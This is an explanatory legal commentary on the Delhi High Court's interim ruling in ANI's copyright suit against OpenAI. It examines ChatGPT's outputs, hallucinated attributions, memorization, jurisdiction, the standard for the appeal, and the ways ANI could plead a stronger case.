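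ANI also complained that ChatGPT had attributed to it statements and news developments that it never published, Mishra reports in *Delhi HC to hear ANI's copyright appeal against OpenAI on September 14*. At the first hearing, ANI's counsel cited the interview that Rahul Gandhi never gave and warned that such inventions could damage ANI's reputation and even cause public disorder, according to Tech.co's *Indian News Agency Calls OpenAI Out for Content Abuse*. OpenAI replied that these errors, usually called hallucinations, were a limitation of the model and had not harmed ANI's reputation.

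The judgment doesn't resolve this dispute. None of the four issues that Justice Bansal framed concerns invented stories, and he mentions such stories only when summarising ANI's argument about the American case against Cohere. In a dispute over an invented story, a company can't rely on his finding of no substantial copying, because the story may copy nothing.

Suppose QuayBrief writes, "ANI reported that the ferry's captain had been drinking," but ANI's report doesn't say that. ANI could complain that QuayBrief had used its name to make a false story credible, and the captain could sue for defamation. A link to ANI's real report would let careful readers find the error, but it might also make those who don't open it more likely to believe the false claim.

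One possible claim is trademark dilution, which means weakening a famous mark. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (Sookman, 2025) explains that a New York court allowed such a claim to proceed over AI answers that carried a publisher's marks but not its content. The court did not decide whether the claim would succeed. ANI would have to establish a claim under Indian law on trademarks, passing off or defamation, with evidence of what users saw and how it affected ANI's reputation.

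QuayBrief could check every statement it attributes to ANI against the fetched page and remove the attribution if the page doesn't support the statement. Rewording a report reduces the risk of copying but increases the risk of misattribution, because the model has more chances to change the meaning. Quoting keeps the meaning but may take ANI's expression. For the captain's account of how the ferry lost its anchor, a short, exact quotation with a link is probably the best choice, because it would be accurate and, on Justice Bansal's provisional view, the words would belong to the captain.

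## Was it a narrow escape for OpenAI, and could the result change?

OpenAI won comfortably on ChatGPT's answers, but the win covers little beyond the examples in ANI's plaint. ANI's appeal is unlikely to change that part of the result. ANI has a better chance if it returns to the trial judge with older articles or with a claim about retrieval that it has actually pleaded.

### How narrow was it?

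The phrase "narrow escape" comes from the title of an August 2026 LiveLaw article by Krishna Ravi Srinivas, a professor at NALSAR University of Law in Hyderabad, and Feba Sara Vinu, a research assistant there. Their argument doesn't support that title on outputs, where they think the ruling is strongest. They call the mismatch between the articles' dates and the models' training "near-dispositive". Their doubts concern jurisdiction and the word "research", which the judge stretched to cover AI training although Parliament has never passed an exception for text and data mining. They suggest OpenAI's win could look narrower if later courts limit "research" to human researchers. That would weaken OpenAI's defence of its training copies but wouldn't affect the finding about ChatGPT's answers.

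The article also makes the escape look narrower than it was by describing ChatGPT's answers as nearly identical to ANI's reports. Justice Bansal found that they shared only part of one quotation, and the output claim as a whole failed more because of that comparison than because of the dates.

On his blog TechnoLlama, Andres Guadamuz calls the output part of the judgment an "undisputed win" for OpenAI, with a few points left for trial. That describes the margin better than "narrow escape" does. But OpenAI won so clearly partly because ANI disputed little of its case. A better-prepared publisher could avoid several of the findings.

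| Finding | Why ANI lost | What another publisher could do |
|---|---|---|
| The models had not memorized the articles | ANI's examples came out after training | Test older articles with search switched off |
| No general ruling on retrieval | The plaint did not raise it | Plead it |
| No copying in the seven illustrations the judge did not examine | Counsel neither argued them nor answered OpenAI's note | Set out each answer beside the full article |
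| Saroj Devi owned her words | ANI had no assignment from her | Obtain assignments, or rely on the reporter's own prose |
| Anyone may use the facts | Supreme Court precedent | Nothing |
| News requires closer similarity than a song does | The judge's own view of the law | Challenge it on appeal |
| Money would compensate ANI | ANI had offered OpenAI a licence | Very little, if it sells licences for a living |

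Only the rule on facts binds every Indian court, because it comes from the Supreme Court. Justice Bansal's views on quotations and on the threshold for news are provisional. Srinivas and Vinu expect that other Indian litigants will have to address the ruling as a precedent. They are probably right, but a later judge could easily distinguish a provisional finding about two examples.

If ANI had shown that ChatGPT, with search off, could reproduce 200 words of a 300-word report from 2019, it would have undermined the findings on memorization and copying. It would also have weakened OpenAI's defence of its training, which rested partly on the lack of proven memorization.

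ANI would still have faced the judge's objection that an injunction would hurt Indian AI development and millions of users. That objection is strong against an order to stop storing or training on ANI's articles, but much weaker against an order to stop ChatGPT repeating a list of named articles, which few users would notice. OpenAI had already blocked ANI's website voluntarily, so it would have struggled to argue that a limited filter would do it serious harm. With better examples and a narrower request, ANI might have had a real chance of an injunction over outputs.

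### The contradiction over jurisdiction

Srinivas, Vinu and Guadamuz all criticise the reasoning on jurisdiction. OpenAI had argued that the training and output claims were separate, and that ANI had to show that an Indian court could hear each one. In paragraph 54, Justice Bansal declined to separate them because the output claim "is based on training of the LLM" and the output appears in Delhi. Thirty paragraphs later, he found that those outputs probably came from live web pages rather than from training.

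The order of the judgment helps explain this. The judge dealt with jurisdiction first, when he was considering ANI's allegation that ChatGPT repeats memorized articles, and courts commonly accept a plaintiff's allegations as stated when deciding whether to hear a case. He could also reply that even a retrieved answer depends on training, because the model learned to write from its training data. But that link is too loose to be useful, because it would connect every answer ChatGPT gives, even a recipe, to every article in the training data.

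The contradiction has limited effect because the judge gave separate reasons for hearing each claim. ANI's principal office is in Delhi, and ChatGPT produced the disputed answers there. Those facts support hearing the output claim regardless of how ChatGPT generated the wording. For the training claim, the judge relied on the chain of events that began with access from India.

That second argument is open to attack because the case Justice Bansal cited for it is a poor comparison. In *Neetu Singh v. Telegram* (2022), the Delhi High Court held that the messaging service Telegram could not escape a suit over pirated course materials by keeping its servers in Singapore. Those copies circulated among users in India, while OpenAI's training copies didn't circulate at all, which is why Justice Bansal called the training private.

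The court's two advisers disagreed on this point as well. Arul George Scaria thought accessing data from India did not bring foreign training under the Indian statute. He noted that Getty Images had not pressed its training claim in London because the training happened outside the United Kingdom. Adarsh Ramanujan thought the court should consider the whole process, including the transmission of the data from India.

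OpenAI has challenged the finding. Reuters' *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad* (2026) reports that the company argued in a filing of 21 November that merely accessing content doesn't breach copyright, and that Indian law doesn't extend to training on foreign servers. ANI replied that the training starts with taking content from its website in India. Reuters owns 26 per cent of ANI, though it says it isn't involved in the agency's business practices.

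If OpenAI succeeds, ANI could lose its training claim in India, but the output claim should survive. ANI would then struggle to argue in Delhi that a model's parameters are themselves an infringing copy, because OpenAI could say it made and kept them abroad. OpenAI could say the same about a search index or a fetched page, but not about ANI's words on a screen in Delhi, so ANI's safest claim may be that OpenAI communicated those words to the public.

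OpenAI's other argument against the output claim is that ANI obtained its examples as a ChatGPT user, and ChatGPT's terms of use send disputes to the courts of San Francisco. ANI answered that its statutory rights have nothing to do with that contract. This seems right, because otherwise any copyright owner could lose the right to sue at home by typing a test prompt. But Justice Bansal's analysis does not mention the terms, so OpenAI may raise them again.

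### The appeal

ANI appealed to a division bench, a panel of two judges of the same High Court. According to Bar and Bench's *ANI files appeal before Delhi HC challenging denial of interim relief*, the court listed the appeal for 8 September 2026 before Justices V. Kameswar Rao and Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora. The bench did not sit that day. Mishra notes that Justice Rao had recently been appointed Chief Justice of the Patna High Court.

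Justices Arora and Avneesh Jhingan took up the appeal on 15 September. They asked OpenAI to respond before they made any order, and set the next hearing for 5 December, Hindustan Times reported. Mint's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI's reply on ANI plea to stop ChatGPT* adds that Kapil Sibal, who had argued for the Broadband India Forum before Justice Bansal, asked the judges to hear an intervenor again because the case had "global implications". Press reports since then have covered the appeal rather than the suit, which was due back in court on 11 September.

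ANI's reported grounds of appeal mostly concern training. ANI argues that Indian law permits only specific kinds of fair dealing, unlike the broader American doctrine of fair use, and that "private or personal use, including research" doesn't cover commercial exploitation at scale (Mishra, 2026, *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling*). It also argues that OpenAI gained no right to store its articles merely because anyone could read them. These arguments don't address the finding that ChatGPT's wording differed from ANI's. The ground that comes closest is the translation right, which is relevant only to Saroj Devi's remarks. The bench could therefore overturn the ruling on training and leave the ruling on outputs in place.

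### How far can the appeal judges go?

The Supreme Court of India set the usual limits on appeals over interim injunctions in *Wander v. Antox* (1990), a dispute over the brand name of a calcium tablet. A single judge refused an interim injunction, a division bench granted one on appeal, and the Supreme Court restored the refusal. It held that an appeal court should not replace the first judge's discretion with its own unless that judge acted arbitrarily, capriciously or perversely, or ignored the settled principles on interim injunctions. If the first judge's view was reasonably possible on the material, the appeal court should not overturn it just because it would have decided differently.

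ANI is in much the same position as Antox was before the division bench. The standard protects Justice Bansal's comparison of the texts particularly well, because a reasonable judge could easily conclude that ChatGPT had reworded the four headlines. It also protects his weighing of public interest against ANI's losses, which is a typical exercise of discretion.

A mistake of law is easier to overturn on appeal, because a judge who applies the wrong test has not exercised the discretion properly. ANI could reasonably argue that the judge was wrong to compare whole works or to set a higher threshold for news. To obtain an injunction over outputs, however, ANI would also have to show that the error affected the result, and a partial quotation and four reworded headlines are very little evidence of that. It would also have to overcome the findings on convenience and irreparable harm.

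*Wander* is less of an obstacle to OpenAI's challenge on jurisdiction, because whether the Indian statute applies to copies made abroad is a question of law. The appeal could therefore leave ANI worse off than it was in July.

ANI can't easily repair its evidence on appeal either. Indian appeal courts normally rely on the lower court's record and admit new evidence only in limited circumstances, such as when a party could not have produced it earlier despite due diligence. ANI has owned its archive all along, so new tests based on it probably wouldn't qualify for that exception and would belong in the trial court.

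### Can ANI plead a better case?

Guadamuz writes that the question of retrieval will have to wait for the trial, as Ramanujan had recommended. But Indian courts decide the case that the parties have pleaded, so ANI would have to amend its plaint before a trial could reach the question.

Order VI, Rule 17 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets a court allow amendments to pleadings at any stage if they are necessary to decide the real dispute. Once the trial has begun, a party must also show that it could not have raised the matter sooner despite due diligence. ANI would struggle to show this, because one of its own illustrations asked ChatGPT for the latest news from ANI's website, so ANI should apply early. Justice Bansal framed the four issues of November 2024 for the purposes of the interim application, so ANI can argue that the trial has not yet started.

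OpenAI might object that the amendment comes too late, but it could hardly claim surprise, because web search was one of the most contested issues in the final arguments, according to *ANI v OpenAI*, the commentary on the hearings. Time limits shouldn't be a problem yet either, since a copyright owner generally has three years from an infringement to claim compensation. For answers from September 2024, that period ends in September 2027. ANI could instead file a separate suit over retrieval, but OpenAI would probably cite the rule that a plaintiff may not split one claim between two suits.

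ANI would need less new pleading to rely on older articles, because it has already alleged memorization and described its nine examples as illustrations. It could present a 2019 report as further evidence of the same claim, though it would have to identify each article. But in a commercial suit like this one, a plaintiff must file the documents in its possession with the plaint, and needs the court's permission and a reasonable cause to add them later. It helps ANI that the records of a new test did not exist in 2024, but OpenAI would ask why ANI had not used the articles then, since they already existed.

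ANI might not need different articles if it tested newer models. A model trained in 2025 or later could have learned from the reports of August and September 2024 that were too recent for GPT-4o, since OpenAI's block on ANI's own site did not cover subscribers' copies. The interview with Saroj Devi could then be a fair test of memorization if the tester switched search off and looked for ANI's own sentences as well as the quotations. ANI would have to extend its plaint to cover the newer models.

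ANI could also apply for a second interim injunction if it had fresh evidence. Indian courts generally expect new facts or changed circumstances before they reconsider interim relief, and OpenAI would argue that ANI could have run the same kind of test in 2024. ANI's best answer would be a long match from a newer model. At trial, ANI would no longer have to show that it needed urgent protection. Its licence offer, which counted against it in July, could become evidence of how much OpenAI should pay.
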